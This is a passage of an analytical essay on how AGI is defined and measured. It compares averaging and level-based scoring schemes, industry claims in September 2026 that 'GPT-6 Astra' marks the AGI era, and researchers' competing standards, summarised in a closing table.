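Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied other kinds of average to the same scores. The ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. To avoid that, Fourati replaced each zero with a millionth. GPT-5 then scored 16%, compared with 58% on the ordinary average (a point higher than the figure in the table). A measure that combines a range of averages, from lenient to strict, gave 24%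 for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

These results depend heavily on the small number substituted for a score of zero. If that number had been a hundred-millionth instead of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 10%. If its score for storing memories rose from zero to 30%, the ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. The same improvement looks minor by the ordinary average but like most of the way to AGI by the geometric mean. Neither is obviously right, because nobody has measured how far strength in one ability can make up for the lack of another in actual work.

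The paper warns about "capability contortions", its name for using one ability to hide the lack of another. Its main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in its input because it can't store memories. The adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning during the ARC games did something similar. The paper's definition still takes more account of learning than the *Nature* article does, since its scoring includes storing memories and adapting to feedback.

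### Levels instead of a total

Two years earlier, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had proposed a different scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which separates performance from generality. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The highest level requires a system to outperform everyone (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). Each level has a narrow and a general version, so SHRDLU counts as emerging narrow AI and the go program AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI. A system counts as general at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks.

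Under this scheme, the chatbots of 2023 were "emerging AGI". They were competent at short essays and simple programs, but not at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people mean by "AGI", and no system had reached that level.

A system that was excellent at nine abilities but couldn't learn anything lasting would score 90% under the other definition. Under DeepMind's scheme, it might be a virtuoso at most tasks and yet might not qualify as general at all, because DeepMind counts the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. The scheme's levels, however, give little information about how broad a system is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scheme for treating breadth as a choice between narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of it.

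In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed a profile of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. They would give the same new, unpublished tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of people the machine beats on each faculty. They give no overall score and assess what a system achieves, not how it does so.

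They suggest that a machine above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, but this is true only of each faculty separately. If the faculties were independent, just one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The faculties tend to be correlated in people, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be. A machine that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than most people. Chen and his co-authors could fairly object that this is a higher standard than we apply to one another.

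### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The executives used none of these schemes in their statements of September 2026. At a press briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did in the company's agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

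Four days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang therefore had an interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

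Brockman's wording fits what LaCroix and colleagues call strategic polysemy. Most listeners will take "the AGI era" to mean that AGI exists, but the phrase "spiritual concept" doesn't commit anyone to a specific claim. He was more direct in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

He could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. DeepMind's researchers placed that definition at the "virtuoso" level, two levels above "competent". The published evidence falls well short of it, since AI matched or beat paid professionals on only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition is a value judgment, because which work counts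 as valuable depends on wages and institutions. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction can be checked, although a few such gaps would not settle whether Astra has most human abilities.

The AGI Society, which supports a conference and a journal on the subject, responded within a week with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither man named a definition, test or threshold, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's game, Nils Nilsson's employment test, Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't account for. For Turing's game and the Lovelace test, the only evidence the paper could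 cite came from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on ordinary benchmarks were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The AGI Society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities. It also distinguishes Astra from the other systems OpenAI was announcing. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof that month, and Astra helped formalize and check it. A company can have one model that is good at research and another that is good at office software without either being general.

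The comparison includes a test of ten very different tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed in advance that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus pointed to these tasks when he answered Huang. Marcus's earlier list included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Many people would fail some of those, so this standard is also stricter than the one we use for one another, but a machine could meet it.

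### General since 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks general AI had arrived about three years before Brockman and Huang said so. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay in Noema, he and Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than later computers, but it already had the key property of generality, and the essay argued that the early language models had it too.

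He made the case again in September 2026, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He argues that generality is separate from level of ability. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general although they could barely produce coherent language. Predicting the next word is a single task, but in his view it takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can do an open-ended range of other things. He calls language "AGI-complete" for this reason. People who lose language through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics, but he argues that language models have no such division between language and other abilities.

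DeepMind's researchers accepted the point about breadth but rejected the conclusion. They put the claim at the level of "emerging AGI" because they thought a model that writes code or does sums without being reliably correct is not yet good enough. Another weakness of the comparison with ENIAC is that a programmer had to supply the many different procedures that made ENIAC general. We call people intelligent partly because they find the procedure themselves, and GPT-4, one of the models covered by the essay's claim, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in the table above.

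Two other pioneers of the field told Musser that even the models of late 2026 fall short. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet. He expects it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason better. He is using the learning sense, and he counts the experience a system has before a test, which the ARC scores leave out. But Bach asks for more than human efficiency, so a machine could equal people in every respect and still not meet his standard.

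Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is a weak objection to the claim that Astra has general intelligence, which is usually defined as matching what a capable person can do. He also complains that Astra lacks a creative spark. That is a reasonable requirement, since some people have one, but Goertzel would need to say how anyone could recognize it. The unusual combinations of ideas that mathematicians found in OpenAI's proofs might be an example, though a different model produced them.

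### What would change their minds

The positions differ in which evidence could ever count against them:

| Position | Sense it requires | Would its holder accept a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: general AI is here | Performance, over many fields | In principle, but the article names no failure that would be enough |
| Brockman and Huang: it has arrived | None stated, probably performance | They named no test that a system could fail |
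| Agüera y Arcas: it arrived by 2023 | Performance, with great breadth and a low standard | Perhaps a model that mastered language and gained no other abilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: not yet in 2025 | Mostly performance, partly learning | Yes, a score of 100% |
| Morris and colleagues: only "emerging" in 2023 | Performance, plus learning new tasks | Yes, the required percentile on most tasks |
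| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: not here | Learning, and partly process | Yes for Marcus, who accepts eight of ten tasks |
| Bach: not here | Learning | Yes, a compact system that learns from little |
| Goertzel: not here | Performance, including creativity | Probably, but he gives no way to recognize one |
| Vannacci: not shown | Process | Only behavior that the known mechanism can't explain |
| Maudlin: not shown | Process | Not from behavior alone, though evidence about how the system works could count |
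| Feser: impossible for computers | Process, with a real grasp of meaning | No |

Marcus and Chen disagree about something testable, whereas Feser and Chen could agree about the result of every test and still disagree about whether a machine is intelligent. If a model started an unfamiliar job without special preparation and still remembered the corrections it received a month later, Marcus would lose one of his best arguments. If it repeated the same mistakes every day, Chen would have to explain why we should still compare it to Hawking or the oracle rather than to a very well-read person who can't form new memories.
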